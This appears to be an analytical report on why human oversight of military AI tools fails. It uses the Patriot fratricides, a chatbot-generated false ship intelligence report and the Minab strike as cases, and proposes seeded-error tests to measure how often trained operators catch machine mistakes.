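Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, acknowledges these gaps but writes that the episode appears to be a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible, but the evidence doesn't establish it. Accepting the chatbot's conclusion without consulting the manifest would fit the definition well, but an analyst who checked the manifest and misunderstood a technical description would have made an ordinary analytical mistake, even though the chatbot had made it first.

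The evidence of miscalibrated trust is better for the people who received the report. According to CNN, the report's familiar format apparently made its flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers associate that format with trained analysts who weigh their sources. Because a chatbot can reproduce the format without doing that work, the format is no longer good evidence that anyone has weighed the sources.

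The step from chatbot to report was also a handoff, and it seems to have lost information. Readers needed to know that the claim about nuclear components rested on a chatbot's inference. If the report had stated this prominently, someone would probably have examined the sources before the aircraft took off. CNN found that AI systems and safety procedures vary across the military and the intelligence agencies, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

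The speed of the decision may have mattered too, but nobody has reported how long officials had between receiving the report and launching the operation. A cargo ship usually takes days to reach port, which suggests there was time for at least a brief check of the manifest.

A similar mistake could have happened without AI. In 1993 the United States accused the Chinese container ship Yinhe of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, but an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who did not question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see its sources. The chatbot may therefore have helped people make an old kind of error faster and made the result more convincing.

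### Why a late check worked at sea but not at Minab

The officials who stopped the boarding checked the intelligence on which the report was based. At Minab, several people seem to have reviewed the target without checking whether its database label was correct. Just Security points out that even a military lawyer who examined the site carefully would have found it a lawful target if the record was correct.

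Extra reviewers help much less when they all depend on the same record. Suppose three reviewers each catch 70% of wrong targets and their mistakes are unrelated. Then 2.7% of wrong targets will get past all three (0.3³). But if all three only check the target against the same database, an error in that database will get past them every time. In the Minab case, one person with a recent photograph and the authority to remove the target might have helped more than several additional approvals.

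The claim about the ship was also more likely to draw scrutiny than the school's target record. A Chinese ship with nuclear cargo would have been extraordinary news, so senior officials had good reason to ask how the analyst knew. The school was one of more than 1,000 targets on the first day and was apparently labelled as an ordinary military building. Its record gave reviewers no particular reason to examine it more closely.

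The ship operation was easier to stop late. Commanders could recall the aircraft, and a boarding party would have discovered the mistake by opening the containers, although by then the United States would have seized a Chinese ship. At Minab, the first visible sign of the error was the explosion at the school.

The ship case does not show that late checks are reliable. One success is not enough to estimate a catch rate, and this one came when aircraft were already airborne. Other false reports may have led to operations without anyone discovering the error, and staff may have quietly removed other schools from the Iran target list before the war. To estimate the catch rate, the military would need to know how many wrong reports and targets reached its reviewers, including those nobody noticed at the time.

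## Why both kinds of red team can miss these failures

A commander might expect red teams to find out how often operators catch a machine's mistakes. The argument that neither kind of team will do so has four premises:

1. Plan-focused red teams judge a staff's reasoning, usually on paper, and take the output of the staff's software as given.
2. System-focused red teams test whether someone can break the machine, and treat its operator as a fixed safeguard.
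3. When a machine is wrong, the harm depends on how operators respond under real conditions.
4. Neither kind of team measures that response.

If all four premises are true, a unit could pass both reviews and still shoot down friendly aircraft. The evidence for premise 3 is good. The other three seem to describe usual practice fairly well, but premises 1 and 2 are too strong as stated, and premise 4 rests mostly on an absence of evidence.

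### Premise 1: reasoning on paper

A key assumptions check, a devil's advocate and a premortem all need documents, a room and people who know the plan, but not a weapon or its crew. When Central Command's red team disputed the forecasts about Afghan forces and Assad, it could examine those claims from a desk.

There is less evidence that these teams take software output as given. Gerber argues that AI planning tools make it more important to check assumptions, and wants an assumption audit in every plan review. A team following her advice would ask where a target list came from and how old the data were, which would have been worth asking about Minab.

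The same team might also list "the crew will notice if the computer is wrong" as an assumption. The team could call the assumption doubtful, but its methods produce no evidence about crews, so it could not tell the commander whether crews would notice nine errors in ten or only three.

### Premise 2: the operator as a safeguard

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that AI red teams focus on flaws in individual models and overlook how models, users and their surroundings affect one another. The paper is mainly about commercial generative AI, so it is only indirect evidence about military red teams.

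Patriot's history is more direct evidence of the assumption, although it concerns manufacturers and testers. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that Raytheon described Patriot as having automated operations with a human override. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) reports that people working on the system knew it sometimes misclassified tracks and assumed that operators would compensate, an assumption "never verified empirically during testing".

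Engineers have made the same assumption outside the military. In a March 2026 opinion article for Military Times, Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, describes the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine. It stopped with an obscure error message so often, sometimes hundreds of times a day, that pressing a key to continue became meaningless to operators. Software faults contributed to six overdoses, three of them fatal. An engineer who found those faults but counted on the operator to stop the treatment would have badly underestimated the danger.

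Premise 2 is less accurate for exercises, where a cyber red team plays the enemy and attacks while a unit is working. The result then depends partly on what the unit's operators do. The premise fits best when a team tests a model or network in isolation.

### Premise 3: the catch rate

A simple formula expresses the third premise:

chance of a wrong action = chance the machine is wrong × (1 − catch rate)

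Suppose a tool is wrong 2% of the time and its operators catch 90% of the errors. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 20 are wrong, and the operators catch 18 and miss two. If the same operators catch only 30% of the errors under pressure, they miss 14, seven times as many, even though the tool's error rate is still 2%.

A team that tested only the machine would find a 2% error rate in both situations. It could still help by finding a flaw whose repair halved the error rate, which would reduce the errors that get through under pressure from 14 to seven per 1,000. But a commander who assumed a 90% catch rate would have expected only two, even without the repair. To get down to two with a 30% catch rate, engineers would have to reduce the machine's error rate to about 0.29%.

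A catch rate of 30% is plausible. The students in Skitka's flight simulator rejected about 35% of the automated aid's wrong recommendations, and the clinicians in Kenya kept about 42% of the harmful recommendations out of the final record. There is much less evidence that pressure alone would lower the same people's catch rate from 90% to 30%. In one experiment, for example, pathology experts did not abandon correct estimates for wrong ones more often under a time limit.

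The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that short decision times turn human supervision into rubber-stamping. Its main example is Patriot, but it gives no measurement of how often supervisors catch errors. ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence. The RAF inquiry estimated that the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, in which case a five-second rule would not have helped. Hawley puts the time at less than ten seconds, which is almost certainly too short to get an answer from headquarters, though a minute might be enough. ARI accepts that time is not enough without training and a suitable display.

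The formula leaves out correct recommendations that operators reject. If they reject 1% of the 980 correct ones, that adds about ten wrong decisions per 1,000. When the catch rate falls, the total then doubles from about 12 to about 24 instead of increasing sevenfold. For a missile-defence crew, some of those ten could be failures to engage real missiles.

The catch rate also has to be measured on the errors the machine actually makes. An attacker might alter a photograph so that software labels a bus as a missile launcher, while anyone who looked would still see a bus. A good inflatable decoy might fool both the software and the person. A red team that reported only how often the model failed might rank the two attacks equally, although the decoy would be much more dangerous.

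### Premise 4: what the teams measure

A US cyber red team could report how many wrong recommendations operators accepted, but it is not required to.

The Defense Science Board described the Pentagon's missile-defence red teams in 2003, a few months after the Patriot shootdowns. Some teams worked out what countermeasures an enemy might build, usually with little input from the people developing the defence. Others studied the American system in detail to find weaknesses an enemy could exploit. One long-running programme asked small groups of young officers and civilian engineers to design countermeasures without classified information about the system. The groups often built their designs, and several worked well enough to demonstrate in flight tests.

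All these teams were trying to defeat a missile defence. In the board's account, none examined how a crew would respond to a false alarm. This is fairly good evidence about missile-defence red teams at the time but weak evidence about red teams today, many of whose reports are secret. Premise 4 is therefore probable but not established.

### Both teams at a Patriot battery in February 2003

The table lists what each kind of red team would probably have reported if the Army had sent one of each to a Patriot battery in Kuwait in February 2003, a month before a crew shot down the Tornado. It is based on what investigators learned later, so it probably makes the teams look more perceptive than they would have been.

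| Subject | Plan-focused team | System-focused team | What neither would have measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification of aircraft | The plan relies on transponders that have performed badly in exercises | Mode 4 often fails to identify friendly aircraft | How often a crew would fire at a friendly aircraft that did not reply |
| Classification of tracks | The criteria cover missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq has | A descending jet can appear as an anti-radiation missile | How many false symbols a crew would reject within a minute |
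| Communications | Some batteries may have to operate without a wider picture of the airspace | Jamming or a missing link can isolate a battery | Whether an isolated crew would become more cautious |
| Mix of traffic | Friendly aircraft will greatly outnumber missiles | Probably nothing | Whether crews who had trained for missile attacks would adjust |

Much of this information was available. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) covers a briefing by the Army's lessons-learned centre, which said that too few aircraft had been positively identified in earlier exercises and tests in the region, and that transponders had been overloaded when too many systems queried them. It also said that Patriot control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the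 air. A plan-focused team could have learned this by talking to instructors.

Acting on the two reports might have saved the Tornado. Engineers could have tightened the criteria, or commanders could have kept the battery out of action until its communications equipment arrived, without measuring the crew's catch rate. The argument is therefore weaker for the Tornado than it first appears. Both teams would probably have missed how the crew would respond to the false symbol, but the system-focused team could have found why the symbol appeared. It would have had to fly a friendly jet's landing approach past the radar, and a team imitating Iraqi forces might not have thought of that.

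By contrast, nobody could have found the exact F/A-18 failure in February, because commanders only began putting launchers on standby after the Tornado was lost. A test of battalion staff might have shown that some directors did not fully understand automatic mode. But someone would have had to test the new procedure during the ten days between the two shootdowns to discover that ordering launchers to "ready" now had the same effect as ordering them to fire.

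There is no public sign that a red team of either kind examined the batteries before the war. The Defense Science Board's *Patriot System Performance* (2005) lists the briefings the board received on Patriot from Army and Air Force investigators, Raytheon, a joint team that evaluated combat identification, and many others, but it names no red team. This evidence is fairly weak, because the board's full report is classified and a red team might have examined the batteries without briefing the board.

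Testers had examined related problems. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, told Government Executive that joint tests had found communications problems in identifying aircraft as far back as the early 1990s.

### Don't good red teams already include operators?

Some red teams do test people and equipment together, and the practice is old. In the summer of 1945, after Germany's surrender, the British staged a full-scale mock raid on a captured German air-defence network in Denmark to test their electronic jamming. The Defense Science Board counts this as a successful red team, although the raid was somewhat artificial, since no German fighters took part and most of the operators were inexperienced. Today, opposing forces at American training centres fight mock battles against units that use their own equipment.

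These exercises show that a red team can involve operators, but the operators usually face an enemy. In 2003 the aircraft were friendly, and an opposing force has little reason to imitate a friendly jet with a broken transponder. Someone would also have to record each machine error and how the crew responded. The result of the mock battle would not show this, because a crew could shoot down friendly aircraft as well as every attacker.

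Exercise organisers may also limit surprises. The board criticised Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American military experiment, as more of a demonstration, because its organisers had arranged events so that the opposing force could not act freely. Operators in such an exercise mainly meet situations the organisers have planned.

System-focused red teams do sometimes measure people, as in phishing tests. Security red teams send employees fraudulent messages to see who will click on a link or give away a password. The share of messages that employees reject is a kind of catch rate.

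A phishing test measures whether people resist an outsider who is trying to deceive them, whereas a Patriot operator has to doubt a system that the Army has taught crews to trust. An operator who ignores a missile warning also risks the crew's lives, far more than an employee risks by ignoring a suspicious email. A soldier who never falls for phishing might therefore still accept a false track. A team could adapt the method quite easily, however, by inserting false tracks without warning and counting how many the crew rejected.

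### Was the official definition broad enough?

Under the board's 2003 definition, red teams could challenge assumptions, and the board explicitly included challenges to military units in training. A commander could therefore have ordered a team to test the assumption that operators will catch the computer's mistakes, and called the work red teaming.

This objection refutes the view that red teams exclude operators by definition, but it does not show that anyone gave a red team the job. Members of the board's own task force said they had rarely been told their objective clearly when they served on red teams. Without a clear objective, a team tends to do what its members know how to do, so strategists will read plans and engineers will attack equipment.

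### The specialists who were responsible

One could also object that the blame lies with human-systems specialists, not red teams, because the specialists are responsible for how soldiers and equipment perform together. The Army had such specialists in MANPRINT (Manpower and Personnel Integration), a programme it set up in the mid-1980s. After the 2003 shootdowns, the officer responsible for Patriot's requirements asked how 20 years of this work had missed the problems that Hawley and his colleagues were describing. They reviewed the old assessments and test reports to find out.

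The early assessments concentrated on controls, displays and the opinions of experienced users, which suited a manually operated weapon. As Patriot became more automated, its operators increasingly supervised a computer, but the specialists kept using much the same methods. Some of the problems of 2003 had begun to appear in earlier tests. They were usually described as isolated training issues that could be fixed later, and most were never fixed. The programme missed other problems because they involved automation, operators' tasks and training together, and it assessed such subjects separately.

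The specialists also lacked authority. When a test reveals a hardware fault, the programme manager has to produce a plan for fixing it before the Army releases the equipment, and an independent evaluator tracks the plan's progress. After a test of new Patriot software around 2006, the evaluator concluded that it could not require the commands responsible for training to produce a similar plan for the crews' problems. It could tell the commands about those problems, but they did not have to reply.

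The objection is right about who should have found the failures, but these specialists had that job and missed them too, so assigning the task is not enough. Hawley says his team came under "enormous pressure" to support releasing the new software and leave the problems until later. An independent red team reporting to a senior commander might resist such pressure better, though it would still depend on that commander to act.

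### Is the gap obvious only in hindsight?

Investigators who know how an accident happened can easily overestimate how predictable it was. That risk is somewhat smaller in the Patriot case because Hawley wrote his warning in a 1992 paper, before the accidents. He recalls that a senior member of the Army's investigating team later told him he had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war. Anecdotal reports also described near misses with friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War.

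This is Hawley's account of his own foresight, and it does not show how many other warnings from the period proved wrong. He also claims, more modestly, that researchers in his field are good at predicting what kinds of errors people will make with a machine but very weak at predicting when or how often. So the Army could have known in 2003 that crews might accept a false track and still not have known whether to expect one shootdown or none. A measured catch rate would have reduced that uncertainty but not removed it.

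The later software test is better evidence against the hindsight objection, because by then the Army had investigated the shootdowns and knew what to look for. Crews in the test still made similar mistakes far too often, including simulated fratricides. According to Hawley, the request to release the software mostly ignored the problems with crews' performance and training. Hindsight cannot explain this, because the people involved already had the test results.

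### How broad should AI red teaming be?

Researchers disagree about whether AI red teaming should cover the people and organisations that use a system. Majumdar and colleagues think it should. They propose one level of red teaming for the model and another for the whole system, from the first idea to its retirement. During design, for example, the red team would ask how users might come to rely on the system too much and whether it communicates uncertainty well. The team would include engineers and specialists in the field where people will use the system.

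For a military tool, this would be a clear improvement on testing the model alone. But at the design stage there is no finished machine or trained operator, so the team could only predict overreliance, and someone would have to measure it later.

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) calls for computer scientists and social scientists to study red teaming itself, including who does the work, in what institutions, and how it affects their well-being. These questions are worthwhile, but a military could answer them all without learning whether its operators catch errors.

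*The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes technical red teaming as testing whether "the thing" does what it should. It proposes a separate name, violet teaming, for work that combines attack and defence with attention to institutions and the public. The separate name makes it harder to mistake a test of the model for a test of how people use it.

There are good reasons not to stretch the older term "red team". Gerber complains that it has become "more branding than practice", and cites a 2024 study by the research institute Data & Society which found that organisations often use red teaming for appearances. If the term covers reading a plan, breaking into a server and observing a crew, a contractor can truthfully say that a red team examined a weapon even if nobody watched a soldier use it. Majumdar and colleagues partly share this concern, since they consider red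 teaming only a small part of the testing AI needs.

A narrow definition risks letting each team treat operators as someone else's responsibility. It still seems safer for military systems, provided that every report states whether trained operators took part and, if so, how many of the machine's errors they caught. Readers could then see when operators had not been tested, whatever the team called itself.

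### Concept, duties or practice?

The official definition of a red team in 2003 was broad enough to include operators, and the British had tested an air-defence network with its operators in 1945, so the concept is not the main cause of the gap.

The gap is partly due to how the military assigned duties. The specialists responsible for studying soldiers and machines together could not make the training commands act on their findings, and there is no sign that anyone asked a red team to measure how Patriot crews responded to errors.

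Patriot testers saw aircraft misclassified before the war and saw crews make similar mistakes after it, but the Army kept postponing the remedies. That delay seems to have been the main problem, so another team with the same findings might have made little difference unless a commander had to respond to them. With newer tools such as Maven, the larger problem may be what red teams are assigned to test, because there is no public evidence that anyone has measured how often Maven's users reject a wrong target.

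## Tests that include trained operators

A military needs human-systems integration testing, which measures how people and a system perform together, to find out how often operators reject a wrong target. Trained operators use the system, or a close simulation of it, while testers record what they do when it is right and when it is wrong. A usability test is narrower and might show that a crew can find the fire button quickly, but not whether the crew will fire at a false track.

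### What US rules require and what they only recommend

The main binding document is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024. It governs operational testing of systems that use AI or act autonomously. In operational testing, typical users try a system under realistic conditions. The armed services' test agencies must evaluate human-machine integration under eight headings. Two of these are whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it leaves the conditions it was built for, and whether they can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent a bad outcome. Each programme's test strategy must also include a plan for evaluating the human-machine team.

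A catch rate, the share of errors that users notice, would be a natural way to measure whether they recognise unexpected behaviour, but the manual does not call for one. It also does not set a pass mark, tell testers to plant errors or require a comparison group that works without AI. It lists workload but defines it as how much work the system, rather than its operator, can handle. The manual does call for quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of operators, so a satisfaction questionnaire alone should not be enough. Still, an agency could measure operators' attention and heart rates without learning how many wrong recommendations they accepted.

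The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test methods for them mature, so it would not have covered the chatbot behind the false report about a Chinese ship. It probably covers Maven's vehicle detection, but not the language model built into the same software.

Two other documents offer advice that programmes are not required to follow. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO, published a framework in April 2024 that sets out 13 human-systems concepts for testers to consider when they write a test strategy. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is for teams that test a system while engineers are still developing it. It recommends early work on human-systems integration and calibrated trust, because problems in these areas are expensive to fix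 later.

The guidebook does not focus on systems whose only AI is hand-written rules, since ordinary software testing already covers them. Patriot's classification software in 2003 was of this kind. The exclusion makes sense for testing the software, but a crew can put too much trust in hand-written rules as easily as in a neural network.

All three documents appeared to be current in mid-2026. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications* still listed the manual in July, with no changes. In June, the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* listed the guidebook and no replacement for it. The CDAO's website still linked to its framework in July, but this is weaker evidence because offices often leave old documents online.

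### Fewer people to check the tests

The manual came from the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently checks whether new weapons work before troops receive them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to its staff. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) reports a reduction from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports a larger cut, from 126 civilian posts to 30, because it counts authorised posts, some presumably vacant. Hegseth also ended the office's contractor support within seven days. He expected to save $300 million a year.

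A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. According to Legis1's summary of the findings, a stoppage on a support contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months.

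Programmes on the office's oversight list must submit their test plans for its approval. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes in the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast track for new weapons. The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of that track. Its own staff warned that the services could use fast tracks to avoid legally required operational tests. The staffing cut may not fully explain the low coverage, since GAO mentions several factors behind the office's decision to shorten its list in 2025.

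Opinions differ on how much the cut matters. CBS News reported that Robert Behler, who ran the office during the first Trump administration, said the office would be unable to meet its obligations to Congress. Former officials told Defense One that the office's second opinions might get worse but that safety might not suffer. The services conduct the tests themselves, and nothing published so far shows that any of them dropped a test of operators because of the cut. The manual still applies to AI systems on the fast track. However, the cut leaves fewer outsiders to ask why a service that wants to field a weapon quickly has barely measured the crew's performance after measuring the software's thoroughly.

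### What 20 years of Patriot assessments missed

Testers can run many tests without learning whether a system's crews catch errors. In his review of 20 years of work on Patriot, Hawley found that testers had seen symptoms of the crews' problems before 2003. But none of the assessments he could find discussed the two underlying problems. Operators were losing effective control of an increasingly automated system, and supervising it took far more expertise than the Army gave them.

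Hawley acknowledges that some specialists may have understood this and left it out of their reports. The reports also never mention the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island or the Vincennes shootdown, although researchers in the field had widely discussed both and Patriot's operators had a job similar to that of the operators in both cases.

One reason for the neglect was that the Army treated soldiers' performance as part of "supportability", alongside matters such as maintenance, rather than as part of how well the weapon worked. Testers therefore concentrated on hardware and software and relied largely on questionnaires to learn about the crew. Questionnaires are useful for finding an awkward menu but much less useful for finding automation bias, because a crew that has never seen a false missile track can honestly report that the system is easy to use.

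Before the 2006 test of new Patriot software, the test unit completed its training events but did not reach the required standard of performance. Test planners then rewrote parts of the script to suit what the crews could do. Hawley describes the likely result with GAO's term "hollow test", meaning one that satisfies the requirement to hold a test but provides little information about the system. If a poorly trained crew shoots down a simulated friendly aircraft, testers can't tell whether to blame the software or the training, and a good performance may be due to the easier script.

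The Army's evaluators concluded from the 2006 test that operators needed more training for the new software than the Army's standard provided. But the training commands were not required to act on this finding. Hawley cites a remark attributed to General Eric Shinseki, a former Army chief of staff, that lessons are not learned until something changes as a result.

### Joint Activity Testing

Researchers at Ohio State University began developing a method called Joint Activity Testing in 2020, mainly for medicine and defence. It compares how people perform when an AI is right, mediocre and wrong. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), by the method's developers, describes the approach and their largest study. In outline, a test goes like this:

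1. Testers collect realistic cases with known outcomes. They choose some on which the AI does well, some on which it struggles and some on which it fails badly.
2. They recruit people who do the job, or are training for it.
3. The participants judge cases with and without the AI's help. If designers are considering several displays, participants try each of them.
4. Testers score the judgements against the known outcomes.
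5. They compare the scores separately for good, mediocre and bad AI performance, and do not combine them into one average.
6. The organisation uses the results to accept the tool, reject it or invest in improving it. If people failed to notice the AI's errors, the developers recommend helping them to recognise and recover from errors in general, because correcting only the errors that appeared in the test will leave others.

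In the largest study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive care cases. Every case included the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Some also included an AI prediction of the percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, some included AI annotations highlighting relevant data, some included both, and some included neither. Participants rated their concern for each patient on a scale up to ten. They did well if they were more concerned about patients who turned out to have emergencies than about those who did not.

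Participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The researchers seem to have measured how well participants separated emergencies from other cases. Suppose that without AI, participants gave emergencies an average concern rating of 7 and other patients a 4. A 100% decline would eliminate that three-point gap, and a 120% decline would mean they rated the other patients slightly higher than the emergencies.

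Some of these cases were easy for the nurses on their own but difficult for the algorithm. Even on those cases, the algorithm's wrong predictions moved the nurses' ratings in the wrong direction. Annotating the prediction made little difference, even when the highlighted data contradicted it. Mike Rayo, one of the researchers, says in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away".

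An average would have hidden most of this. If an AI made people 60% better in 95 cases out of 100 and 110% worse in the other five, they would still be about 50% better on average. A hospital might reasonably accept that if the five cases were minor, but it would need to see them separately to know whether they were.

The study is a limited guide to military crews because most participants were undergraduates, and they rated old cases with no patient in danger. If everyone saw the same ten cases, a different ten might have given a noticeably larger or smaller decline, however many people took part. AI Frontiers adds that neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. That fits poorly with the mammogram experiment, in which very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions best. Given this mixed evidence, a commander should probably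 test veteran crews rather than assume they will cope.

*Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review of several approaches to designing for people and machines, calls the group's work promising but "not yet definitive". The method is also slower and more expensive than running software on its own. A cheaper first step is to inspect the design. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) offers 14 rules of thumb for this, meant to support functions such as noticing events, making sense of them and coordinating. Such an inspection might have caught the missing climb-or-descent indicator on Aegis. But Rayo says even a technology that does well on the rules probably isn't ready until someone has tested it with people.

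### A worked test for air-defence crews

Suppose the Army wants to test a new classifier that labels each radar track as a friendly aircraft or a missile and recommends whether to fire. The system needs a crew's approval to fire, except in the final part of the test. The numbers below are illustrative.

**Preparation.** The testers recruit 84 trained crews from ordinary units. Each crew must first pass a skills test on the equipment it will use, so that poor training does not make the results hollow. The testers then divide the crews at random into three groups of 28:

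- Crews with the classifier's advice and three minutes to decide on each apparent missile.
- Crews with the classifier's advice and one minute to decide.
- Control crews with one minute and no advice. They see the same track data, IFF replies and flight schedules as everyone else.

Each crew works an eight-hour simulated shift with 200 tracks, of which 194 are friendly aircraft and six are missiles. The missiles arrive after long quiet periods. The test uses a far higher proportion of missiles than crews met in 2003, when there was about one for every 4,600 friendly sorties, because a shift with that ratio would usually contain none.

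A seeded error is a wrong machine output that testers plant to see whether operators catch it. In this test, the classifier labels five friendly aircraft as missiles and one missile as friendly. Crews that receive its advice see ten missile alarms, half of them false. A crew that believes every alarm will shoot down five friendly aircraft, while a crew that ignores them all will let at least five missiles through. The classifier labels 20 other aircraft correctly but with low confidence, which provides the mediocre performance that Joint Activity Testing also examines.

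Crews must have a fair chance of catching each error. In this test, every false missile moves slightly slower than a real one would, and crews could confirm whether a missile is real with a two-minute radio call to headquarters. The ratio *r* of available time to checking time is therefore 1.5 for crews with three minutes and 0.5 for crews with one.

**Forced handoff.** In the last half-hour, the testers switch the system to automatic mode with its launchers on standby, as some units did in 2003. Half the crews that have advice then change their officer in charge, and the old officer has two minutes to brief the new one. The other half keep the same officer. A false missile track appears, and headquarters orders the launchers to "ready". An officer who understands the mode will realise that obeying the order means firing. The testers run this part last so that the confusion cannot affect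 the earlier results.

The table gives the measures for each of the four failures.

| Failure | What testers measure | Most useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Catch rate on the seeded errors; how often crews looked at other evidence before deciding | Shots at the same five friendly aircraft by one-minute crews with and without advice |
| Miscalibrated trust | Crews' estimates of how many alarms in ten would be real, compared with the tool's record | Estimates and checking in conditions where the tool is more and less reliable |
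| Compressed decision tempo | Share of radio checks finished before the crew decides | Catch rates with three minutes and with one |
| Brittle handoff | Time until the officer can correctly state the mode; wrongful launches after the order | Crews that changed officers and crews that did not |

Before the shift begins, the testers should ask each crew how much it trusts the real tool in specified conditions. The seeded errors make the classifier much less reliable than usual, so a crew whose trust matches the real tool's reliability would look overconfident if testers compared that trust with the classifier's performance in the exercise. The testers should also count how many of the five real alarms each crew ignores.

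Comparing crews matters more than any single score. Suppose one-minute crews with advice fire at 30% of the mislabelled aircraft. If three-minute crews fire at 10%, lack of time is a large part of the problem. If they also fire at 30%, and the logs show that most never called headquarters, automation bias is the likelier cause and extra time will not help much. If the control crews fire at 30% of the same aircraft without any advice, the tracks are hard to identify, and the classifier may have done no harm.

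### Why testers have to plant the errors

A good tool seldom makes mistakes, so testers who wait for natural ones may see none. If the classifier is wrong once in 1,000 tracks and its errors are independent, the chance that it makes no error in 200 tracks is:

0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

About four in five such exercises would therefore contain no machine error at all. Even if the crews performed perfectly in those exercises, the testers would learn nothing about how often crews catch errors. The testers would need about 3,000 tracks to have a 95% chance of seeing even one error. A modest comparison needs 62 errors in each group, which would take about 62,000 tracks, or 310 eight-hour shifts, per group.

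Planted errors should resemble the machine's real ones, because a crew might easily catch a crude fake but miss a subtle mistake. The Department of Defense manual requires testers to keep an independent set of test data that they never share with the developers, including examples unlike those in the training data. Testers could run the classifier on 100,000 recorded tracks from such a set without a crew. At one error in 1,000, it would make about 100 mistakes, and the testers could choose errors to plant from these.

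### How many crews the test needs

Chance alone can make one group accept more wrong advice than another. Suppose that crews with three minutes accept 10% of wrong recommendations and crews with one minute accept 30%. Testers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power) and no more than a 5% chance of announcing one that does not exist (its significance level). The standard formula for the number of trials in each group is:

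*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two acceptance rates, 0.1 and 0.3, and *p̄* is their average, 0.2. The value 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. The result is 61.6, so each group needs about 62 independent trials. Detecting a smaller rise takes many more, about 199 trials per group for 10% to 20% and about 686 for 10% to 15%.

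A trial here means one wrong recommendation put to one crew. Giving 13 crews five false alarms each produces 65 trials, but these contain less information than single trials with 65 crews, because a careless crew will probably be careless each time. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the required number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of trials per crew and *ρ* measures how strongly a crew's responses resemble one another. If *ρ* is 0.3, five false alarms per crew give a multiplier of 2.2. Each group then needs about 137 trials, which means 28 crews instead of 13. If each crew responded the same way to all five false alarms, *ρ* would be 1 and each group would need 62 crews.

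The value of 0.3 is a guess, and testers would have to estimate it from a small pilot. Eighty-four crews is a lot, since the whole coalition had about 60 Patriot fire units in Iraq, though each would have had more than one crew. Testing each crew with both time limits would reduce the number needed, but half the crews would have to start with each limit because they might learn from the first session. The handoff produces only one result per crew, so with 28 crews on each side, testers could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise in wrongful launches from 10% to about 42%.

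Even if 62 independent crews each rejected one seeded error, the true rate at which crews accept wrong advice could still be as high as about 5%.

### Why the results may flatter the crews

Six errors in 200 tracks is 30 times the classifier's normal rate. People check a machine more carefully after they have seen it fail, so crews will probably catch more errors late in the shift than they would in service. Their response to the first seeded error is the best guide to their normal behaviour. But using only that error leaves 28 trials per group, and the chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 30% falls from 80% to roughly 46%. It is better to spread the errors over several weeks of ordinary simulator training, without telling crews which sessions count. This takes longer and works only if crews do not warn each other.

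An exercise also cannot reproduce the fear of being killed. A crew in a simulator may wait for the radio call when a frightened crew would fire, and people who know that testers are watching tend to be more careful. A bad result should therefore count for more than a good one. If crews accept false tracks in a calm simulator, commanders have strong grounds for concern, unless the crews did not take the exercise seriously. Crews that reject the false tracks might still do worse in combat.

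Software updates make the results out of date. An update could halve the classifier's error rate and still introduce a mistake that crews have never seen, such as confusing missiles with a particular drone. The manual requires programmes to monitor systems after fielding and to set their own criteria for further testing. A programme could sensibly repeat a smaller version of the test whenever an update changes which tracks the classifier gets wrong. The testers would need new crews or new errors, since the original crews would remember the old errors.

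Seeded errors can also cause harm if testers handle them badly. Testers should use them only in simulators or on equipment that cannot fire. Afterwards, they should tell crews which errors were planted and how often the real tool fails. Otherwise, some crews may return to their units distrusting the tool and ignore a real missile.

### What each kind of red team could contribute

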